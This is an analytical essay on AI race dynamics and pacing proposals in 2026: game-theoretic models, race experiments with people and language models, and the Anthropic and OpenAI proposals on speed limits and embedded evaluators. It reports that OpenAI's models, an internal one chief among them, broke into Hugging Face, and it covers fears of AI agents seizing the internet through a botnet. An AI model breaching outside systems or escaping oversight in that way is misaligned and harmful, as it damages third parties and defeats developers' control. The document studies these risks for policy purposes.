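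AI companies' own warnings strengthen the argument for government control. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a Trump-aligned think tank used Anthropic's statements about the dangers of advanced AI to support the Pentagon. If a product might be as dangerous as its maker claims, it is strange to leave one private firm in charge of it. Anthropic also expects to need the government's help against the most capable state hackers, which further supports the argument.

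A single national project could also end the race between companies in the same country, which would reduce the danger in most versions of the 2013 model. But it could raise enmity between countries. China may see OpenAI and Anthropic as businesses, but it could hardly see an American state programme to build superintelligence that way. Katzke and Futerman think China would be willing to risk war to stop such a programme.

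The other main objection is that government control of AI could concentrate too much power at home. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" and wanted firm limits on how democracies use AI on their own citizens. Katzke and Futerman's warning about a coup also applies here. A government already has the police, the army and the courts' enforcement powers, and giving it sole command of the most capable AI would remove one of the few parties able to refuse it.

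Some of Anthropic's supporters also think independence is better for national strength. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials told the appeals court that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI, according to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026). Supporters of Anthropic in this case need not oppose all public control, since a person could think the Pentagon broke the law and still want strict licensing.

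Both sides in the Pentagon dispute claimed to be defending democracy, but Congress had not settled the question they were arguing about. If it passed clear laws on autonomous weapons and AI surveillance, a contract allowing "all lawful uses" would be much safer, and a company would have less reason to write its own limits. Without such laws, the limits depend on whether one executive refuses to sign and whether another supplier will sign instead.

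## Models and experiments on whether rivals can slow down, 2025 to 2026

If no law makes every developer slow down, each will do so only when it expects to gain from it. The 2013 model suggested that a close race would lead developers to speed up instead, but its teams choose their precautions once and cannot react to one another. Three models from 2026 reach very different conclusions about when self-interested rivals would hold back. One implies that even the prospect of extinction would deter nobody, another that fear of losing control can persuade two states to stop, and a third that either restraint or an all-out race can persist under the same conditions. Researchers have also had several hundred people, and then seven language models, play a simplified AI race.

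### A danger that cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, has two players decide when to deploy AGI, with the United States and China in mind. Whoever deploys first becomes the leader and the other player the follower. Waiting makes the system safer. After τ years of safety research, the chance that it does what its owner wants is

π = 1 − e^(−λτ),

where λ measures how quickly the research pays off. If λ is 0.35, for example, the chance is about 50% after two years and 75% after four.

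Let V be the value of a safe AGI, S the follower's share of it, I the cost of deploying, and D the harm a catastrophe does to each player. The leader can expect

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the follower can expect

SπV − (1 − π)D.

The catastrophe costs both players the same amount, so it drops out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better as soon as V exceeds

I / ((1 − 2S)π),

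which doesn't contain D at all. But deploying is better than getting nothing only if V exceeds

(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". Inside it, each player expects to lose by deploying but would lose even more if the other player deployed first. A worse catastrophe widens the region, because a larger D raises only the upper limit.

Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), deploying costs 10, a catastrophe costs each player 100, and two years of research have brought π to 0.5. The suicide region then runs from V = 20 to V = 120. If V is 60, the leader's expected payoff is −30 and the follower's is −50, so both rush to lead because losing 30 is better than losing 50. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the expected payoffs would be −80 and −100, and both would still rush. Two more years of research would raise the leader's expected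 payoff to 10, but neither player can count on the other to wait.

The rush gets worse if each player thinks it is the more careful one. Each then has an extra reason to deploy first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. It equals D multiplied by the difference between the chances of success a player gives itself and its rival. If each player in the example gives its own system a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%, the premium is 10. That offsets the whole cost of deploying, so the lower limit falls from 20 to zero. Tan names Amodei, Musk and Altman as people who have justified racing in this way. In his model, a greater fear of catastrophe gives such people more reason to hurry.

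Tan's weakest assumption is that if one player waits, the rival deploys at the same moment with the same chance of disaster, so neither player can choose a world in which nobody deploys. That world would be worth 0 to both players, which is better than −30. If the rival instead deploys with probability p, waiting is worth −50p on average and deploying is worth −30, so a player should wait if p is below 60%. If D doubles, that threshold rises to 80%. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters again once there is real doubt about whether the rival will deploy.

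The model fits the last days of a race better than the years before them. Tan makes a similar distinction when he contrasts his work with RAND's model. In RAND's model, players choose before the race has begun, and restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

Tan suggests two ways to eliminate the suicide region. A regulator could require a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. To make the leader as cautious as society would want, the deposit would have to be 2D, because a catastrophe harms both players. Tan concedes that nobody could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but he thinks smaller deposits would help. Alternatively, the players could agree to share the prize. In the example, the region disappears if the follower gets about 45% of the prize.

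Tan also predicts that a smaller disaster would not slow the race, because the prize would be as large as before. OpenAI's pauses in training after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 don't fit this prediction well, although the company was launching new models again by November.

### Two states that can pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of the system, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses takes no such risk. If the winner keeps control, it receives a payoff of 1 and the other state receives 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states lose C, which can be much larger than 1.

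The chance of winning depends on a state's lead and on σ, a measure of how much luck is involved. Let k be the 15% risk and q the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. If the rival pauses, pausing is in a state's own interest when C is at least

(W/k)(1 − e^(−k/σ))q − 1.

If the rival races, C must be at least

((1 − k)W/k)(e^(k/σ) − 1)q − 1.

With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, values that the paper uses for its main case, the formulas give these thresholds:

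| | Tied state | Leader with a 90% chance of winning | Laggard with a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| C needed if the rival pauses | 1.59 | None | 3.66 |
| C needed if the rival races | 8.86 | 0.97 | 16.76 |

Two tied states will both race if C is below 1.59, and both will pause if it is above 8.86. Between those values, each state wants to do whatever the other does, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. The range is wide because a tied state that pauses alone sees its chance of winning fall from 50% to 18% and still suffers if its rival loses control.

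If one of the two states has a large lead, it will probably win even if it pauses, so it gains little by racing. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 10% to 33% by racing while the leader pauses, and it will race if C is below 3.66. The leader will pause even if the laggard races, provided C is above 0.97. When C is between these two values, the chance of a catastrophe is about 5%, compared with 15% if both race. When C is above 3.66, the only stable outcome is for both to pause.

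If both rivals greatly fear losing control, it is therefore easier to get unequal rivals to slow down than tied ones, because unequal rivals don't need to trust each other. When the fear is more moderate, the opposite can be true. At C = 2, tied states could sustain a mutual pause if they trusted each other, but a state that was behind would break it.

A larger role for luck also favours restraint, because a burst of speed is then less likely to decide the race. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds for tied states to 0.76 and 2.16. Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 instead lowers them to 0.81 and 5.91.

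The model's weak point is its definition of a pause. If both states pause in the model, one of them still wins, and its superintelligence is certain to be safe. This is closer to careful development that always succeeds than to a moratorium. A real moratorium would postpone the benefits, perhaps for decades, and could not guarantee a safe system at the end. Both differences make pausing less attractive than the model's thresholds suggest.

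The paper cites expert statements, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs that states' estimates of C are rising. Those estimates may be rising, but a government can found a safety institute and still prefer to race. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely.

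### Two companies that choose their speed

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximising companies that can change course at any time after seeing what the other does, which neither of the previous models allows. Each company chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), while safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk as long as the more capable company stays at or below the safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research can handle. Above it, a disaster may strike at any moment and would permanently end both companies' profits.

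A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. Companies value future profits less than present ones, by a discount rate r. In the simplest version, the yearly chance of disaster is the same at every point above the threshold. The outcome then depends on how that chance compares with two cutoffs:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth both companies gain by racing instead of keeping to the speed of safety research, or "pacing". If the risk is smaller than this, racing is worthwhile even when both companies take the danger into account. The upper cutoff is the growth a company gives up by slowing down. If the risk is larger than this, a leader would slow down for a while even if its rival never did, and all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are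 both equilibria.

Suppose α is 20% a year, β is 10%, r is 30% and g is 0.5. The cutoffs are then 5% and 10% a year. With a 6% yearly risk, and both companies starting level at the safety threshold, the company's future is worth the following multiples of its current annual profit:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company paces | 4.00 | 2.78 |
| Company races | 4.76 | 3.85 |

If the companies couldn't change their choices, each would race, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But a company that keeps to the speed of safety research can start racing when it sees its rival speed up. The rival then gets close to 3.85 instead of 4.76, less than the 4.00 it had before. Both companies can therefore keep to the slower speed out of self-interest. They can also get stuck in a race that neither prefers, because a company that slows down alone gets only 2.78.

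In the pacing equilibrium, tied companies race while they are below the safety threshold, where speed is harmless, and slow to the speed of safety research when they reach it. If they start above the threshold, they pause until safety research catches up, but only if the wait is short (up to about four and a half months in the example). Otherwise they race, because a pause doesn't make existing models any safer, and they would keep running the risk while giving up growth. Companies that wait too long to slow down may therefore no longer have a selfish reason to do so.

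Faster safety research helps but may not end the race. If the risk is constant, both cutoffs shrink towards zero as g approaches 1, so even a small danger eventually rules out racing. Fudenberg and Koh also examine a risk that starts at zero and grows with the companies' distance above the threshold. Racing then remains an equilibrium however close g gets to 1, provided the risk doesn't grow too steeply. When safety research is nearly as fast as the companies, racers pull ahead of it very slowly, so the danger from racing shrinks along with the gain. With the rates in the example, racing could remain an equilibrium near that limit if each year's worth of progress beyond the threshold added less than four percentage points to the yearly risk.

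A company that is ahead has a harder choice, because slowing down lets its rival catch up. Slowing down is worthwhile only if the rival will also slow down once it has caught up. In one example, a leader whose rival never slows down gets a payoff of 0.3396 if it holds back until it is caught and 0.3448 if it races immediately. The difference is only about 1.5%, but a profit-maximising company would still race.

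All of this depends on companies seeing each other's speed. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between developing a model internally and deploying it, during which rivals can't see the model. In the example with a 6% risk, pacing lasts only if the delay is shorter than about ten and a half months. With a longer delay, a company can gain a large enough lead to make cheating worthwhile before its rival notices. At a 9% risk, pacing would last even with a delay of about six years.

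Their most doubtful assumption is that everyone knows where the safety threshold is and that nothing below it is dangerous. Real developers argue about whether any given model is safe. The version with hidden progress also assumes that internal models pose no risk until deployment, but an internal model played the main role in the Hugging Face break-in. Cooperation between companies is also not always good for everyone else, because in some cases the two companies can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

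### People in a simplified race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simulated AI race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Participants played in pairs, each running a company, and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 against a rival who chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 against a rival who chose Unsafe.

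A game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The 173 games averaged 9.6 rounds. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, or each company won 50 if they tied. But a company that won or tied could lose everything it had earned. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

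In a nine-round game, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 points each if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 if it was 60% and 7 if it was 90%.

The researchers had predicted before the experiment that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their taste for risk, measured by a choice of gambles, would affect their play. The data supported neither prediction. Unsafe choices were about equally common at 60% and 90%. They were more common at 10%, a condition that the researchers added later. (A figure caption states this difference the wrong way round, but the test results and the discussion agree on the direction.)

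The rival's last move predicted a player's behaviour better. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. This fits the idea that careless development spreads as companies respond to each other. However, the result comes from an exploratory analysis, and the effect fell just short of significance in the statistical model the researchers had planned in advance.

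The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both sides had just played Safe, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this was significant in only one of two versions of the full analysis. Players whose own last move was Unsafe chose it again slightly more often when they had a bigger lead. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition itself made people reckless.

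It doesn't test Tan's claim about shared catastrophe either, because only a winning or tied company could suffer the setback. A rival's carelessness posed no danger to players, so those who answered one Unsafe move with another were protecting their chance of the prize.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the game with seven language models and compared the results with those of the 340 people. Fernández Domingos and Han also took part in this research. Each model played 60 times. The shares of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds, across all three levels of risk, were:

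| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite fell between the other two Gemini models.

The averages don't show how differently the models responded to risk. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at a maximum risk of 10% and almost never at 90%. Over whole games, Gemini-3-Flash chose Unsafe 100% of the time at the lowest risk, then 72% and 54% as the risk rose, while GPT-5-nano stayed between 12% and 15% throughout. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people but responded much less to its rival's last move. People also differed from one another far more than most models varied between games.

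These results don't show how cautiously an AI system would run a real company. Pham and colleagues could raise a model's share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points by changing how the prompt described the company executive's attitude to risk. When they tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on its understanding of the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of play only 22% of the time. Policy researchers who use language models in place of people to simulate an AI race could therefore get very different answers depending on the model and the prompt.

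### What would make restraint more likely

Whether a greater shared danger encourages a developer to slow down depends mainly on what it expects its rivals to do. A greater danger makes waiting more attractive if rivals might hold back in response, as it does for the two states and for Fudenberg and Koh's companies. Tan assumes that rivals are certain to go ahead, so the danger is the same whether or not a developer waits and gives nobody a reason to do so.

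The danger is the hardest condition to measure. In the example with the two companies, a yearly risk of 4% leads to racing, 6% allows either outcome, and 11% rules out an all-out race. Anthropic often can't tell from its tests whether a model is above or below a danger threshold, let alone distinguish between these risk levels. Developers will act on their beliefs about the risk, and surveys can record those beliefs but can't check whether they are correct.

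Patience favours restraint if the danger grows as the race goes on, because a patient company gives more weight to the later, more dangerous years. If the risk is constant, patience doesn't change either cutoff. Investors' required returns are a rough measure of patience for a listed company such as Anthropic. They are less informative about a developer that puts power first, since it could be patient about profits and still be desperate to finish first. Governments have their own reasons for impatience, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* mentions the four-year cycle of American presidential elections.

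The size of a lead is easier to measure, at least for released models. Companies' leads over one another typically last only weeks, while China trails the United States by about half a year. In the model of two states, a near-tie like the one between companies requires the most trust. The gap between the countries gives the United States more reason to slow down and China more reason to hurry. But nobody knows how much a lead of a given length improves the chance of winning, so six months could matter a great deal or hardly at all.

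A careless company in the lead may have got there by being careless, so its behaviour doesn't show what having a lead does to a company. In the human experiment, Pham and colleagues found that winners had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. Part of the reason is that Unsafe moves carried them forward.

Seeing a rival's speed helps companies that can respond to each other repeatedly, because they can react quickly to cheating. Knowing rivals' capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous in the 2013 model, where teams choose only once and so nobody can punish a team that gambles. Punishment could also become impossible near the end of a real race. Tan expects monitoring to calm rivals while AGI is far off, but to set off a sprint when a laggard sees that the leader is about to finish. Even before that point, visibility doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Participants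 in the experiment saw each other's every move and still chose Unsafe more than half the time in the first five rounds.

Outsiders can partly judge a developer's speed from its releases and data centres, but they learn about its internal models late. A rival watching only OpenAI's products would have learned of GPT-4 at least six months late. Developers can shorten this delay by letting independent evaluators see models before release, which some offered to do in the autumn of 2026.

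## The campaign to slow the frontier, July to December 2026

The offers to let evaluators inside were part of a wider campaign for restraint, which began after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to prepare for each new level of capability. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

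### A letter from inside the companies

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories a day later, including Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They asked the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if that ever became necessary.

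This asked for less than the open letter of 2023, which demanded an immediate pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed the difference between having the option to slow down and using it now. Some signatories did want to slow down now. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the coming intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and wrote that developers had to coordinate a slowdown to survive.

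The names mattered more than the wording because some of these signatories, unlike most of those in 2023, were in charge of training the models. Their signatures also showed the limits of what they would do alone. A chief executive can slow his own company without asking the government for tools, but he needs help to make his rivals slow down or to check that they have.

### Amodei's September essay

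In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for going further than the letter. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. The second reason was the Hugging Face incident. He thought a more capable group of AI agents that behaved just as badly could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gave no calculation to support these estimates.

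Amodei also explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them for signs of danger was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Scott Alexander had argued in 2023 for saving a slowdown until models resembled the dangerous ones, and Amodei was in effect saying that models had reached that point.

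His plan had three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way.
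- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Amodei conceded that some forms of this would be "legally challenging" and need government support.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and OpenAI followed. Without evaluators inside the companies, nobody could tell whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace, because most of the relevant work happens before release. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with leading developers, also called for such steps. But Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. That is a serious gap, because evaluators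 need to see a company's research methods to judge its speed, and those methods are what the company most wants to hide.

OpenAI again paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. It later cited the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards, which would keep a careful developer from falling behind its rivals, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

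### Six weeks and five principles

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, whereas both of OpenAI's pauses had followed trouble with its own models. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. "A six-week delay is very substantial", Amodei wrote, when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

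With rivals that close, the delay is a real sacrifice, but it is less than a six-week halt. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research continued, so Anthropic may make up part of the time once training begins. Outsiders also have only the company's word that it had planned to start in November. Amodei said that Anthropic would wait longer if its safeguards were not ready in January.

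Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. It began to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It was also replacing outside software with its own where it could, for security. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell on the day Amodei said so.

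The essay's main purpose was to propose a law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Mynavi News between them give the details of its five principles:

| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A report when a developer starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, as well as at release, and disclosure of serious incidents |
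| Testing and audits | Tests by the government or by organisations it licenses, with power to block a release, a training run or internal use |
| Embedded evaluators | Roughly employee-like access for independent evaluators at every frontier developer |
| A speed limit | A wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve the next one, which the regulator could extend |
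| Pacing | Safety and security standards that rise with capability, and power to stop training or deployment that falls short of them |

Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. He also wanted developers to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the regulations.

The speed limit is the most original of these ideas. It applies to internal use, which the delayed launches of 2026 mostly left alone. Suppose a new model makes research m times as fast and its developer may not use it for w days. As long as work on the next model takes longer than the wait, that model arrives

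w(1 − 1/m)

days later than it would have done. Anthropic is trying out a voluntary wait of 14 days, during which it can still use the model for security and safety research. If the model makes research one and a half times as fast, this sets Anthropic back by less than five days, while a legal wait of 60 to 90 days would set it back by 20 to 30. If the model makes research ten times as fast, the same legal wait costs 54 to 81 days.

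The rule therefore has little effect while people do most of the research and a much larger one as AI takes over. In the extreme case where a model could build its successor overnight, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year and a 14-day wait about 26. That makes the rule a sensible brake on recursive self-improvement, which is what Amodei intended. Its weak point is that the wait would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could avoid it by improving its models in many small steps. Evaluators would also have to judge whether staff who used a new model for security research during the wait were in fact doing capability research.

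### A limit on height instead of speed

OpenAI made its own proposal the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future, and asked other developers to make the same commitment. They warned that a system might be hard to control even if its makers had designed it to follow human intentions, because people might not understand what it was doing.

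Amodei's speed limit would eventually allow a developer to build a system of any capability, whereas OpenAI's limits would stop progress at each threshold until developers could show that their safeguards were good enough to continue, and the first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The idea came from an essay that Pachocki had published on 22 November.

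Such limits need a measure of capability that every company accepts. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. A model that always gave the correct word a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model would have a lower one. Perplexity takes little computing to calculate and doesn't depend on exam questions that a company might have trained on. But it mainly reflects pretraining. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the later stages of training used about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024, and projects that this share will reach 55% by late 2026. A model could become much better at hacking during those stages while its perplexity hardly changed, so the limits would have to rely heavily on the other tests.

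### Washington puts the lead first

Altman and Amodei now both wanted shared limits, but the American government did not. Trump attacked Amodei's September essay and said that the United States must not lose its lead over China (Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026). After visiting China in November, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, also said that American companies had to stay ahead, because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

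Congress may be more receptive. The Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their Senate leader, said AI would be a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the administration would veto anything the Democrats passed and that they were unlikely to find enough Republican votes to override it. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful and thought Republicans had seen the consequences of doing nothing.

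Trump and Amodei disagree about whether to slow down, but both want to keep China behind. In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to stop selling advanced chips to China, prevent smuggling and crack down on distillation. He also accepted that if democracies slowed by more than the American lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how big the lead is and on what China would do if the United States gave up some of it.

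### How far behind China is, and why

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, has published the most detailed answer. It starts with Epoch AI's comparisons, in which Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. Epoch measures the gap by release dates, but Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's author would therefore add about two months to the American lead.

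ChinaTalk next estimates how far behind China would be without fast following, which means keeping close to a leader by learning from its models, methods and published results. It relies on IFP, an American think tank, which compared the two countries' computing power, including the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, IFP calculated that the 16-fold American advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese companies recover about six and a half of those months through distillation. ChinaTalk adds the six and a half months to the lag that Epoch observed, and concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without fast following.

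ChinaTalk argues that the benefit of following is somewhat larger, because distillation is only part of it. It compares the Chinese companies to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. A company that waits a few months can buy the same specialised training data for much less, use methods that others have paid to test, and learn of promising ideas from published research or gossip, and it may also steal ideas.

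Another possible explanation for the numbers is that Chinese companies have learned to do more with fewer chips, in which case they would keep that advantage if the Americans slowed down. ChinaTalk replies that companies with more chips can run more experiments and so usually find more improvements, and that Chinese discoveries spread to American companies as well. This is a fair reply, but the figure for distillation rests on evidence ChinaTalk itself calls scarce. If distillation is worth less than IFP thinks, efficiency may explain more of the gap.

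### When the leader slows, the follower may slow too

A follower that depends on the leader's work loses some of its own speed when the leader slows down. Let L be the American lead in months, f the fraction of normal speed at which American developers continue, and d the share of Chinese progress that comes from following them. If that share shrinks in proportion as the Americans slow, China draws level after

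L / ((1 − d)(1 − f))

months. With a lead of seven months and American development at half speed, the lead lasts 14 months if China doesn't depend on American progress at all, and 28 months if half of its progress does.

If L is the United States' lead in months and d is the share of China's progress that comes from following it, the United States gains L / (1 − d) months for safety work before China draws level, whether it slows a little for a long time or a lot for a short time. With a seven-month lead, that is seven months if none of China's progress comes from following and 14 if half does. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. Gaining one year would require at least 42% of China's progress to come from following, and two years would require at least 71%. ChinaTalk estimated how many months China gains by following, not how much faster it progresses, so its estimates don't settle the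 value of d. They do suggest that a year is plausible and that two years would be difficult without an agreement with China.

The result also depends on how the United States slows down. One way is to restrict what developers use, for example by limiting their computing power or their use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects this to cost part of the lead but probably not all of it, because each step up in capability takes several times more computing than the last. A 16-fold advantage amounts to four doublings, so if 16 times the computing is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth about three and a quarter. A single cut in American computing would then have these effects, in months:

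| Computing given up | Lead from computing alone | Lead if copying recovers half of it | Lead if copying recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Half | 9.75 | 4.9 | 3.25 |
| Three quarters | 6.5 | 3.25 | 0 |

The last column is probably too pessimistic, since a follower has less to copy as it gets closer to the leader. But the table is based on one cut and no further change. If Chinese companies kept adding chips while American companies could not, the lead would keep shrinking.

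The other way is to let companies keep building while they hold each finished model back for longer to test it. Chinese companies then get new models to learn from later. Suppose they match every American model exactly seven months after its release, and American companies that used to release models at once start holding each new one for six months. China's lag, in months, would change as follows:

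| Time since the rule began | Behind the best released American model | Behind the best internal American model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 | 7 |
| 6 months | 1 | 7 |
| 13 months | 7 | 13 |

By the end, the true gap has almost doubled, which fits ChinaTalk's view that release delays might even widen it. But after six months, China seems to have nearly caught up, because its companies are still drawing on models released before the rule. Politicians who looked only at public rankings would face great pressure to drop the rule just before its benefits began.

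ChinaTalk points out a larger drawback of release delays, which is that they don't pace development. Companies could still use unreleased models internally, so the delays would do nothing about the recursive self-improvement that worried Amodei. They also wouldn't stop anyone who stole an unreleased model from using it.

A crackdown on distillation may give Amodei less extra time than he expects. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk describes a grey market that resells access to Claude in China, and notes that Chinese companies can learn from the code an American model writes even if they can't see its reasoning. If the defences work, China would fall further behind, but it would also depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would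 do less to slow it. If the United States led by 13.5 months and China didn't depend on American progress at all, the United States could gain 13.5 months. It gains almost the same, 14 months, if it leads by seven months and half of China's progress comes from following American work.

Followers also matter because their models can spread dangerous abilities. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* predicts that within months China will match Claude Mythos, the model Anthropic withheld because of its hacking abilities. If Chinese companies keep publishing their best models, each dangerous ability that American companies develop may be freely available about half a year later, and an American slowdown would delay that as well.

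### Objections from both sides

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump. The arithmetic gives his objection some force against a long slowdown, but much less against a delay of a few months. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would count for so little. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh those, it isn't obvious that the United States would still control it.

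A more commercial suspicion is that the leading companies want a cartel. Rivals that agree to hold back normally do so at their customers' expense, and slower progress would let each company earn money from its existing models for longer. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it wants rules that suit itself. His November proposal partly addresses this, because a regulator would decide what to block and the requirements would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. But a newcomer would become subject to those requirements just as it began to threaten the leaders, and a rich company can better afford to leave a new model unused for three months. OpenAI itself says in its essay that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, which is a good reason not to let the companies decide the pace of development.

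The timing also looked convenient. Amodei's first essay appeared two months before Anthropic's shares began trading and the second eleven days after, and a company selling shares to the public benefits from a reputation for care. He agrees that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", since a single company that breaks its promises could endanger everyone. Asking for a regulator that could stop Anthropic's training runs would be an odd way to please shareholders. But a company risks little by supporting a bill that the president would probably veto. The postponed training run is better evidence of sincerity, because the delay sets Anthropic back whether or not Congress acts.

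Mowshowitz thinks the measures are far too weak. He doubts that anyone could write a risk-report requirement that Meta or xAI couldn't easily game, and he notes that Anthropic itself already keeps one safety document for California's law and another that it treats as its real policy. He also objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes developers can build AI safely. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", and Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would still oppose one that included every developer in the world, since the fear of China would then no longer apply. If Amodei would oppose even a universal pause, his case rests on the benefits of AI and his confidence in safety research, and the size of the American lead matters much less than the public debate suggests.

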